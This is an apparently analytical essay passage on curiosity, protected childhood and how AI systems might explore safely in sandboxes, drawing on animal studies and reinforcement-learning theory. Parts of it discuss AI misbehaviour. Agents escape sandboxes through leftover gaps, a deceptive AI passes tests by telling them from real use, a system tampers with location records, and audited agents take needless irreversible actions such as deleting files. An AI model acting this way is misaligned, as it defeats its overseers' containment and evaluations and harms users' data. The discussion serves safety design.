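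Experiments comparing mothers with strangers have also given mixed results. Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*, reviewed studies of children under two facing something ambiguous, such as a new toy. In some studies, the children explored more with an unfamiliar experimenter than with their mother. In others, they approached only after a parent or a more familiar experimenter had given them information. In one study, they looked at the toy more when the mother gave the information but played with it more when the stranger did.

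Expertise may explain part of this. The experimenter usually seemed to know more about the toy, and in one study children explored more after hearing from the more expert adult. The mother was also often nearby while the stranger talked, so these studies rarely compared having a secure base with having none. They do suggest that an adult can encourage exploration by giving useful information, whether or not the adult provides protection.

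Parents can also discourage exploration. The meta-analysis *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* combined experiments in which infants saw a parent react fearfully to something new. Seeing this once raised the infants' avoidance by 0.44 of a standard deviation. If avoidance follows a normal curve, the average infant who had seen the fearful reaction would be more avoidant than about two-thirds of those who had not. A parent's fear may protect the child very well, but it also makes the child explore less.

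### What a parent's presence does to fear

Research on rats has found part of the mechanism. In *Maternal presence serves as a switch between learning fear and attraction*, Moriceau and Sullivan (2006) paired a smell with a mild shock to train rat pups. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* summarizes the results. Pups trained without their mother later avoided the smell, while pups of the same age trained with her present came to prefer it. The mother's presence lowered the pups' level of corticosterone, a stress hormone. When the researchers restored the hormone, the pups learned to avoid the smell even with her there.

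The researchers reversed the mother's effect by changing the hormone directly, which is strong evidence of cause. According to *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma*, the mother's smell reaches the pup's hypothalamus, which reduces the stress response and so quietens the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In human children, the evidence that parents suppress fear in this way is only correlational.

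*Parental presence switches avoidance to attraction learning in children* (Tottenham, Shapiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test with children. The children learned, some with a parent present, that one shape came with an unpleasant sound and another with silence. They then chose between two doors, each marked with one of the shapes. Nursery World's *What research tells us (the science bit)* reports that the children who had learned without a parent consistently chose the door with the silent shape. Those who had learned with a parent had a "modest, yet significant" preference for the door with the shape paired with the unpleasant sound.

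Neither experiment measured exploration of the unknown directly, because the children and the rat pups were responding to something they had already learned was unpleasant. A caregiver's presence can make the young bolder, which probably leads them to explore more, but it can also teach them the wrong lesson about a hazard. The pups had learned to like a smell that came with a shock, and Nursery World reports that the researchers thought this effect might help explain why children become attached to abusive parents.

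### Wild orangutans, and the chance to copy

Wild orangutans are a useful case because young ones spend years close to their mothers and then live mostly alone. *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* (Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra, where observers followed individual orangutans through the day between 2007 and 2019. The comparison relevant here uses 81,153 brief observations of 30 immature orangutans.

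The researchers defined close association as having another orangutan within 10 metres, and distant association as having the nearest one 10 to 50 metres away. They modelled how the chance of exploring changed with age, fitting a separate curve for each distance. Young orangutans explored significantly more in close association (χ² = 1,754, p < 0.001). At both distances, exploration peaked between the ages of one and three and then declined.

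Howard-Spink and colleagues credit social learning rather than the more obvious explanation, that a young orangutan feels safer when its mother is near. An orangutan feeding beside its mother is more likely to notice what she is handling and where she found it, and it may join in because she is feeding. It can also watch her closely from a short distance, which primatologists call peering.

Peering gives some support to the copying explanation. The chance that an immature orangutan explored the food was 33.5 per cent in the hour before peering and 67.7 per cent in the hour afterwards. The young orangutan was probably about as safe in both hours, but by the second it had seen how another orangutan ate the food. However, the observers could not control when an orangutan peered, and one that peered at a food may already have been about to try it.

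The researchers then built a computer simulation of young orangutans learning their diet. With every form of social learning available, the simulated orangutans knew an average of 224 foods by age nine. Without peering they knew 11 fewer, and without peering or close association they knew 72 fewer.

We cannot tell from that last figure whether copying or safety was responsible. The simulation reproduced wild orangutans' tendency to explore more in close association, whatever its cause. Even if wild orangutans explored more near their mothers only because they felt safe, removing close association from the simulation would have taken away the same foods.

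Observing young orangutans while their mothers rest nearby would help separate the effects of protection and copying, since the mothers could still protect them but would give them nothing to copy. The records contain almost no completely unprotected young, because immatures aged one to three had company in more than 99 per cent of observations. The study therefore compares having a mother nearby with having her a little further away, which is a smaller difference than that between protection and no protection.

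### Hard childhoods

If reliable care makes children explore more, children with unreliable care should explore less. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* (2023), Xu and colleagues found that children of about ten to thirteen who described their early lives as unpredictable explored less in decision tasks and were more likely to repeat earlier choices. Lloyd and colleagues reported a similar difference among adults in *Individuals with adverse childhood experiences explore less and underweight reward feedback* (2022).

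The participants were not randomly assigned to their childhoods, so poverty, inherited temperament or lasting stress could have contributed to the difference. The comparison with the mechanic is also imperfect, because he matters only while he is standing by the machine. The participants faced no physical danger during the tasks, so if early care was responsible, it must have had a lasting effect on how they explored.

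In *Early adversity and the development of explore–exploit tradeoffs* (2023), Frankenhuis and Gopnik suggest that adversity may bring forward the shift from exploring to exploiting, as an adaptation to the life an animal can expect. Pelz and Kidd describe a possible parallel in mice. When food is scarce, mouse parents provide less care, and pups that get less care leave the nest earlier and reach puberty sooner. But a pup that leaves early has to find its way around an unfamiliar place while it is still small, so hardship may shorten the protected period without reducing how much an animal explores in total.

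### Other reasons for a long childhood

Even if protection does encourage exploration, long childhoods may have evolved for another reason. One rival theory is that the young need time to acquire adult skills and knowledge. The orangutan study fits this theory quite well. An adult at Suaq eats about 248 different foods. The simulated orangutans that reached an adult-like diet did so at about seven and a half years on average, and wild ones become independent at about eight, as we would expect if the young stay with their mothers until they know what to eat.

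On this theory, exploration is mainly a way to learn what the mother already knows. Gopnik's account gives more weight to discovering what adults have missed. Both could be right, and the orangutans' timing doesn't settle the question. The young may simply learn as much as they can before their mothers stop looking after them.

A second theory is that a young child's brain uses so much of her energy that her body may have to grow slowly, and adults may have to feed her for years while she grows. She would then have plenty of time to explore, but only as a by-product of her slow growth. This theory explains the early years better than the later ones. A child's brain is close to its adult size by about seven, yet children in foraging societies depend on others for food long after that. A supporter could reply that the brain keeps maturing long after it stops getting bigger.

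Both theories weaken Gopnik's argument for premise 3, which relies on the length of childhood, because childhood could be long without exploration being its purpose. They weaken the experimental evidence much less. Harlow's monkeys explored when the cloth mother was in the room and panicked when it was not, and that result doesn't depend on why monkeys evolved to grow up slowly.

### Curiosity and the feeling of safety

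Orangutans also show that surroundings can greatly affect exploration within a single species. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans* (2015), Forss, van Schaik and colleagues placed unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and gave similar objects to orangutans in zoos. The wild orangutans avoided touching the objects even after encountering them for months, while the zoo orangutans began to explore them almost at once. Researchers call this difference the captivity effect.

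Zoo animals are safe from predators, which may be why they are bolder than wild ones. But they also have regular meals, less to do all day and long experience of people handing them strange objects, so comparing them with wild animals doesn't show the effect of safety alone. Safety also doesn't remove the differences between species. Pelz and Kidd point out that most primates are far less curious than humans, even when researchers have removed nearly all the normal risks of exploring.

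An experiment with fish better isolated the perception of danger. Meuthen, Salahinejad and colleagues (2023), in *Transgenerational plasticity of exploratory behavior*, studied fathead minnows, whose males look after the eggs. They exposed some fish throughout their lives to chemical alarm cues from other minnows, and others to plain water. The cues signal that a predator may be nearby. The researchers timed how long each of 1,000 four-month-old offspring took to leave a chamber and explore.

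When none of the fish had experienced alarm cues, smaller offspring came out sooner than larger ones. The researchers expected this, because small fish need more food for their size. The pattern disappeared if the male that cared for the eggs had lived with alarm cues, even when the genetic parents and the offspring had not. The male's experience changed which offspring were bold, but did not clearly change how soon they came out on average. In this experiment, signs of danger changed exploration even though the actual danger had not increased.

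Howard-Spink and colleagues note that orangutans released after being cared for by people sometimes explore more, which puts them at risk of eating poisonous plants. They may explore because they are hungry, since they know fewer foods than wild orangutans. They may also still feel as safe as they reasonably did when people looked after them.

So curiosity in animals can depend on how safe the surroundings seem as well as on age. A fixed schedule that lowers β at deployment copies only the effect of age. To copy the effect of perceived safety, designers would have to make β fall whenever the system detected danger. They would also need to be sure that the system judged safety by the right signs, unlike Harlow's monkeys, which judged it by a block of wood covered in terry cloth.

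## When does a protected environment make a machine's exploration safe?

Harlow's cloth mother made monkeys feel safe in a room without making the room any safer. A sandbox has to reduce the actual danger of exploring, regardless of what the system inside it detects. Researchers who study reinforcement learning mathematically have worked out quite precisely when exploration is dangerous, and we can use their results to see what a sandbox must do.

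### Traps and forgiving environments

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of a trap. A learner has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one possible world, *a* earns a point at every step, while *b* sends the learner to a state where it can never earn anything. In another possible world, the actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, since its first action may trap it, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result in both worlds.

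Researchers measure such failures by regret, which is the gap between what the learner earns and what the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would have earned from the start. An ordinary mistake adds a little regret once, but a trap adds more at every later step. A learner that falls into Kosoy's trap on its first move has a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner risks a large loss whether or not it tries the action.

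Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the question of safety by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Because the learner can recover from its mistakes, it can explore simply by favouring the states it has visited least. But most physical systems, such as a robot helicopter that can crash, would break long before such exploration had finished.

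Other guarantees assume that someone regularly returns the learner to its starting state. Still others compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by that standard, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success, because no action there is better than any other. According to Kosoy, algorithms built to meet guarantees like these across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

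### The theorem about the cat

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens in a dangerous world to an agent that must be able to learn any world it might be in. The standard they examined is asymptotic optimality. Let V be the reward the agent can expect from now on, with distant rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent satisfies the following in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could work out:

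V* − V → 0 as time passes, with probability 1

A weak version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero, so the agent can keep making occasional detours. Neither version counts past mistakes, because V and V* are measured from the agent's present position. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if it does as well as any agent could from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that V never approaches 1, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a course of action could stop looking for anything better.

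From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, the strongly optimal agent will try every plan that a program could carry out there for a fixed number of steps, and will try each one infinitely many times.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries the plan ten times and never again. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one except that the eleventh try brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so it can't distinguish the two worlds and behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it keeps passing up a plan worth 1 for a policy with an expected value clearly below 1, so the gap between V* and V never shrinks to zero. Since the second world is also computable, the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of tries.

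One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never know for sure and might be missing a great deal. A strongly optimal child who kept coming across high places would have had to test this by jumping.

Now suppose that some plan, in some situation that keeps recurring, destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε. The chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the agent must keep trying without limit. The theorem covers any event E, good or bad:

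With probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

E is "inaccessible" if, after some point, the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause E with at least an ε chance of success. For weakly optimal agents, these opportunities may continue, but too rarely to make up any steady share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if E is its own destruction and E becomes inaccessible. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway. But a person who has lost every means of self-destruction has also lost many other abilities, and they mention that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. A baby strapped to a cradleboard is similarly limited. Builders can always make a sandbox safe by leaving the agent almost nothing to do, so safety alone is a poor test of a sandbox.

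### What a child must know by the end

Parents keep a child's world nearly ergodic, meaning she can undo most mistakes, by removing traps, for example with a gate across the stairs. This protection is temporary, so Cohen and colleagues also expect the child's beliefs to be accurate enough by the end of childhood that she makes no false negatives for the rest of her life when she estimates which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A false negative here means judging something deadly safe to try. False alarms do much less harm, since an adult who refuses a harmless mushroom loses only part of a meal.

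This standard is very demanding. Suppose, as an invented example, that an adult meets one unfamiliar and deadly thing a day for sixty years, or about 22,000 in total. To have a 99 per cent chance of never misjudging one as safe, she can misjudge only about one in 2.2 million. She can't learn to be that accurate by trying deadly things, so she has to learn from other people and reason from smaller harms, as when falling off a chair teaches her something about roofs. A home where she never fell would be perfectly ergodic, but it would teach her very little about roofs.

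On this account, a child can safely leave protection because of what she has come to believe, and becoming less curious would not fully substitute for those beliefs. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that an agent they designed may be destroyed even when it isn't exploring, because it has generalized badly from its experience. Lowering β in the reward formula makes an agent less likely to seek out mushrooms, but it doesn't help the agent recognize a poisonous one that it has some other reason to eat.

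### Five hundred risky trials

Suppose each trial of a new action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner. A learner with only one life has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials, and about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99^500) of surviving 500.

If the same learner practises in a copy of its environment that the builders can reset, it will still meet disaster about five times in 500 trials, but each time the builders restore the copy and start again. They are doing the job of the mechanic in the lever game. If each reset takes a minute, they lose about five minutes. They also get about five records of what went wrong, which the learner can use in its next attempts.

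Resets also change which risks are worth taking. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for every step it travels. The direct route takes ten steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route 80. If nobody can replace the robot, though, the safe route has the higher expected total from the twenty-third trip onwards, because a robot taking the direct route has often been destroyed by then.

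Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a related sense, for a process in which the average over many copies equals the average for one copy over a long time. The delivery robot's rewards are not ergodic in this sense. If a spare robot were always ready, the direct route would keep earning more reward, leaving aside the price of robots. A system that is reset after each disaster in training may therefore learn to take risks that would ruin it once the resets stop, unless its builders deduct enough reward for each disaster.

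Builders need about 3,000 trials without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that a trained system's true rate of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing n trials without a disaster would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. If one disaster occurs during testing, the builders need about 4,700 trials in total for the same confidence.

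Drug researchers use the same shortcut, known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A trial in which no patient has the side effect therefore doesn't show that the drug never causes it.

A rate below 1 in 1,000 is not very reassuring if many people will use the system. Suppose it will take a million risky actions, and its builders want less than a 1 per cent chance of any disaster. The rate must then be below 1 in 100 million, and establishing this by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a disaster. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses autonomous vehicles as its example, discusses systems for which the required amount of failure-free testing is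 infeasible, and argues for combining tests with evidence from the system's design.

Builders can do somewhat better by recording how close each trial came to disaster. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response, instead of only noting whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tested more queries, so they could forecast harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

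The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and similar to real use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating published counts from AI evaluations as independent trials. In one evaluation by the AI company Anthropic, for example, the count was the number of tasks, and each task allowed thirty attempts.

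Similarity to real use may be the harder condition to meet. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a simple argument for trusting an AI. If we start with even odds that the AI is malicious, and a malicious one would misbehave on a random 1 per cent of inputs, about 1,000 tests without misbehaviour reduce the odds of malice to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious AI that can tell tests from real use could pass all 1,000 and misbehave afterwards. More tests of the same kind would not help.

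### Simulated and bounded exploration

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an early statement of the engineering idea behind sandboxes. They imagine an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common methods of exploration, such as acting at random or assuming that untried actions are good, do nothing to keep the robot away from the outlet. Programmers can forbid particular actions in advance if the dangers are few and they know them all, but a robot running a power grid could go wrong in too many ways to list.

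One suggestion from Amodei and colleagues is simulated exploration. The more a system explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a real catastrophe. They expected that systems would still need some real-world exploration, because a simulator can't perfectly capture many complex situations. So they suggested that a system could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. This is close to the proposal to lower curiosity at deployment, though their reasoning didn't draw on childhood.

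Another suggestion, bounded exploration, takes place in the real world. The builders find a region where even the worst action does limited harm or can be undone, and let the system explore freely there. A small drone flying high above the ground can try strange manoeuvres because a person or another program will have time to rescue it. Similarly, a toddler can explore a kitchen when the knives are out of reach.

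Moldovan and Abbeel had already defined bounded exploration mathematically. They call an exploring policy δ-safe if the explorer, when recalled, can return home with a probability of at least δ. The explorer also has to know the way. If two maps are equally likely to be right, and the road home leads up on one and left on the other, setting out is unsafe even though a road home certainly exists, because the explorer wouldn't know which road to take.

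Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists can take an impractical amount of computation. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that a computer can check efficiently, although it rules out some safe policies. In experiments that included simulated exploration of Martian terrain, their method explored better than methods that ignored safety, presumably because an explorer that gets stuck stops discovering anything. The value of δ still needs to be chosen carefully, because an explorer with a 99 per cent chance of getting home from each outing has only a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 separate outings.

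### What a sandbox has to get right

The learner with resets lost only time because the example was set up so that the copy had the same dangers as the original, resetting it undid all the damage, and nothing done inside it had effects outside. A real sandbox has to come close to meeting all three conditions.

If a sandbox leaves out an important danger, the learner gets no practice with it, and even 3,000 clean trials don't show whether the learner can handle it. The meerkat pups that ate hard-boiled egg were safe from scorpions during those three days, but most of them could not handle one afterwards. Kosoy cites spacecraft and surgery as cases where a simulation may leave out details that matter. Adding more dangers helps, but Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to avoid the particular pitfalls in its training environments without learning to recognize danger in general.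 Simulated dangers can be harmless, like a stingless scorpion, but they have to resemble the real ones in whatever the learner needs to notice.

A complete reset is harder to define than it seems, because the learner has to keep what it learned or the trials would be useless. The builders therefore restore the environment and keep the learner, along with any damage to it, such as a bad habit that happened to earn reward. To undo that damage, they also need earlier saved versions of the learner and a way to notice that they should go back to one.

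Anything that survives a reset by accident can make a dangerous task much easier for an agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent attempting such a task in several stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Suppose there are six stages, and the agent has a one in ten chance of passing each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs about 1.1 million attempts on average to pass all six in a row. If it keeps the stages it has passed, it needs only about 60. A forgotten file or a login that still works after a reset could let an agent keep its progress.

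The builders also have to prevent effects outside the sandbox, since a reset can't reverse those. If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting the outside world, 500 trials carry a 0.05 per cent risk, but a million trials carry a 63 per cent risk. A good sandbox makes trials easy to run, so builders will want to run a very large number of them, and the containment has to be correspondingly more reliable.

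The theorem implies that this problem is worse for very thorough explorers. E can be any event, including "the agent changes something outside the sandbox". Each reset restores the same flaws, so any way out remains available until the builders repair it. An agent that tries everything will eventually use it, even without wanting to escape, as long as the agent keeps running and the sandbox offers no Heaven. Builders therefore can't rely on a gap being hard to find, and agents have found gaps in some real sandboxes.

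### How much of this applies to practical systems

No practical system has to become optimal in every computable environment. A delivery robot can do its job very well without finding out whether repeatedly hitting a wall would eventually bring endless reward. Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping this requirement, and Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, as some ideal Bayesian agents do. The theorem also assumes that an agent runs forever and gives no timescale, so a robot may be retired long before the result matters.

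Kosoy's two-world example is much simpler but more useful for the proposal. The learner faces only two possible worlds, rather than every possible one, and has only two actions, yet no algorithm is guaranteed to do well in both worlds without further help or knowledge. Designers can give a practical system some of that knowledge beforehand, but they will seldom know every trap.

Practical systems do take irreversible actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 65 unsafe actions found in an audit of AI agents working on long computer tasks. None was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and the agents took 97 per cent of them without acknowledging any risk. Many happened late in a long run, when an agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. Those agents were trying to finish their work, so a lower curiosity reward might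 not have stopped them.

Cohen and colleagues propose having someone else do the exploring. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online post about the paper, Cohen sums up his view as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and says he would leave it to a person or another trusted entity. The paper's agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it defers to the mentor less and less often.

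Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. That is encouraging, but it is generous to assume that a mentor would know where every trap is.

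Other guarantees also depend on mentors. Kosoy's guarantee requires an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never meet the same situation twice. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it knows, so it needs a reliable measure of similarity. An agent without a mentor can sometimes decline to act instead, as in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which addresses a simpler class of problems.

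Plaut and colleagues see mentors as a complement to resets. They argue that a sandbox alone won't be enough because a sufficiently general agent will eventually face situations that its training didn't include, and it may then behave unpredictably. Parents deal with the same problem partly by staying available. A teenager who has never come across a gas leak can call home before she lights a match, if she notices the smell and realizes that she doesn't know what it means.

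## Can curiosity be high in training and low after deployment?

The argument's fifth premise is that designers can lower a system's curiosity before they deploy it. They would do this by reducing β, the weight on curiosity in the reward formula. Whether the system then explores less depends on what the curiosity reward measures and how much of its exploring came from that reward.

### What the curiosity reward measures

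The lever game shows how the usual measures differ. The old lever gives ten points half the time, and the new one either always gives nine points or never gives any.

Prediction error is the gap between what the system predicted and what happened, usually squared. The old lever gives either zero or ten points, so the best prediction is five and the squared error is 25 on every pull. The best first guess for the new lever is 4.5, so the squared error is 20.25 on the first pull and zero afterwards. A system rewarded for prediction error therefore gets more curiosity reward from the old lever than from even the first pull of the new one, although it has nothing left to learn about the old lever. Such a system keeps watching television static for the same reason.

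Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the system's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues measure it with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all the hypotheses the system is considering:

new probability × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

Before the first pull, the system gives "good lever" and "bad lever" a probability of one half each. Afterwards, one has a probability of 1 and the other has 0. The information gain is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or one bit. The system gains nothing from later pulls of the same lever or from any pull of the old one.

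Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time. It is zero for the old lever, where the error stays at 25, and 20.25 for the new one, where the error drops to zero. The system has to pull the new lever twice to measure this drop, so a reward for learning progress comes only after the second pull.

Rewards for information gain and learning progress shrink as the system learns, even if β never changes. Cohen and colleagues describe two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that explore to gain information. Both explore less and less because they start with limited uncertainty and so have a limited amount to gain. Designers would still need to reduce β at deployment, because a deployed system will meet unfamiliar things that its sandbox lacked, and it can gain a lot of information from them. Without that reduction, its curiosity reward would jump just when its designers wanted it low.

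### Switching by the clock or by the place

Designers can lower β as training goes on, or make it depend on where the system is, high inside the sandbox and low elsewhere. Young orangutans show some of both patterns. They explore less after early childhood and more when a companion is near.

Suppose a system does one kind of job repeatedly, and its familiar method earns 10 points. Occasionally it finds an untried method, which it expects to earn 6 points and yield one bit of information. If it considers only the present job, it tries the new method when 6 + β > 10, which means β > 4.

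Suppose β starts at 8 and halves every 1,000 jobs. On the first job, the untried method is worth 14 points and the system tries it. After 1,000 jobs, β has fallen to 4 and the two methods tie, and from then on the system uses only the method it knows. By job 5,000, β is 0.25. If the designers now put a new tool in the sandbox, the system won't try it, although trying it would be harmless. If a customer gets the system after only 500 jobs, β is still about 5.7 and the system will try untested methods on the customer's work.

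Suppose instead that β is 8 in the sandbox and zero elsewhere. At job 5,000 the system still tries the new tool in the sandbox, where it is worth 14 points, and still leaves it alone at the customer's office, where it is worth 6. The designers can bring the system back to the sandbox for more practice whenever they like. This seems to me a better imitation of what a caregiver does, but something has to tell the system where it is. A system that mistook a customer's computer for the sandbox would explore there at full strength. The designers know where they have installed the system, so they should set β themselves rather than let it judge from its surroundings.

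Setting β by location can also give a deployed system an incentive to return to the sandbox. Suppose the system plans several steps ahead and can either finish a job for 10 points or get back into the sandbox and gain three bits of information. If β is 8 in the sandbox, those bits are worth 24 points, so the system would do better to abandon the job or tamper with whatever records its location. Designers can remove this incentive by making a deployed system use the deployed value of β for every future it considers, including those in which it is back in the sandbox.

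These calculations assume that the system recalculates its rewards each time it chooses, but many reinforcement learning systems don't. Training uses the reward to strengthen some tendencies and weaken others, and the finished system acts on those tendencies without using the reward. If designers trained such a system with β at 8 until the last day, then set β to zero and stopped training, its behaviour would not change. They would have to keep training it in the sandbox with a low β until it lost the habit of exploring, and then test whether the habit was gone.

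### Byrnes's case for a temporary drive

Steven Byrnes argues that a system can outgrow its curiosity drive. He divides the brain into a learning part, whose output is useless at first, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which sends it rewards. He expects an AGI built on similar lines to need a curiosity drive among its rewards at the start, when it doesn't yet know anything about the world or itself and so can't reason that information will be useful later. If its designers rewarded it only for inventing a better solar cell, it might never stumble on a first success to learn from.

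Once the same system is knowledgeable and capable, it will have learned from experience that following up surprises tends to help with hard problems. If asked for a better solar cell, it will investigate a strange measurement because that may lead to a better cell, whether or not anyone rewards it for investigating. So Byrnes thinks that designers can "probably" turn off the curiosity drive eventually, and that instrumental curiosity will remain.

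Byrnes also doubts that curiosity is enough early on. A system rewarded only for finding patterns might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people and technology. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that directs their attention to faces, and he expects an AGI to need something comparable. The builders of a sandbox could partly direct the system's attention themselves by choosing what the sandbox contains.

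Designers would want the drive gone because it rewards the system for something they didn't ask for. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter in an introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI, defines "outer alignment" as having built-in drives that track how well the system is following its designers' intentions. A curiosity drive doesn't track this. With β at 8, the invented system gives up a method worth 10 points to its designers for one worth 6, because that earns it more reward. Byrnes worries that an AGI could make the same trade on a larger scale, satisfying its curiosity at the expense of things that people value.

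The chapter defines "inner alignment" as a match between how appealing the system finds an imagined plan and how much its built-in drives would reward it. This match could fail after the switch. Byrnes describes someone who puts on her shoes to walk to a shop for sweets. At first she pictures the sweets, but after enough trips, putting on the shoes feels like a good idea in itself. Similarly, a system that was rewarded for exploring during most of its training may still find exploration appealing for some time after β reaches zero.

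Even if the switch works perfectly, the system still pursues its task reward. Byrnes imagines a programmer who rewards an AGI both for curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. Without the curiosity term, the AGI would pursue only the bank balance, and a capable enough system might do so by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's computers. Lowering β makes a system follow its task reward more closely, which is an improvement only if that reward describes what people want.

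### Exploring with β at zero

The player in the lever game gets no reward for curiosity, but she should still try the new lever when she has ten pulls left. Cohen and colleagues analyze a case in which the future never ends and the agent doesn't know when, if ever, exploring will help.

The agent can take a safe action, which earns half a point every time, or a risky action, which earns nothing until some unknown moment and a full point every time from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 that the moment never comes, 1/4 that it has already come, 1/12 that it comes at the next step, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and scales the total so that earning one point per step forever has a value of 1.

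If the agent always takes the safe action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the risky action once, at the very start. With probability 1/4 it gets a point, knows that it can have one every time, and so has a value of 1. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing for that step and returns to the safe action, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Its expected value is therefore

(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.45) = 0.5875

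Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, the agent explores, although nobody has rewarded it for information.

The agent also stops exploring without a clock or a designer to turn its exploration down. Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and still gets nothing. That rules out every moment up to then, and the probability that the moment will never come rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. One more attempt is now worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 it can get from the safe action, so it stops.

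We can add a trap to this example by giving the first attempt at the risky action some chance of destroying the agent, after which it earns nothing. If that chance is 10 per cent, exploring is worth 0.9 × 0.5875, or about 0.53, and the agent still explores. It refuses only when the chance is above roughly 15 per cent. That is a very large risk for an agent with no curiosity drive to take, and the calculation includes only the agent's own lost reward. If the trap also hurt a bystander, the agent would ignore the harm unless the designers had included a penalty for it in the task reward.

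So designers who want a deployed system to avoid dangerous experiments have to penalize the danger in the task reward or prevent the experiments in some other way.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Byrnes's argument is about systems that learn from scratch. Most of today's agents are built on a language model that has already learned a great deal from human writing, so they may be past the stage where he thinks a curiosity drive is necessary. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put such agents in a new place and gave them no particular task.

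The setting was a simulated island with hills, platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was Claude Code, a programming assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. It controlled a body by typing commands to move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw, and saw the island only as text listing each object's position and shape. A file described it as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning new things. No file gave it a goal, and it received no rewards. Whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

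Thirteen of these agents spent thirty hours each on separate copies of the island. Every hour, the experimenters reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation but kept its folder of notes. The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes to knock them down, and ran experiments on the island's physics. One accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart out of stones in memory of the ring. Another arranged the cubes into a new picture every hour for twenty-five hours in a row, including an anchor and then a sailboat to go with it.

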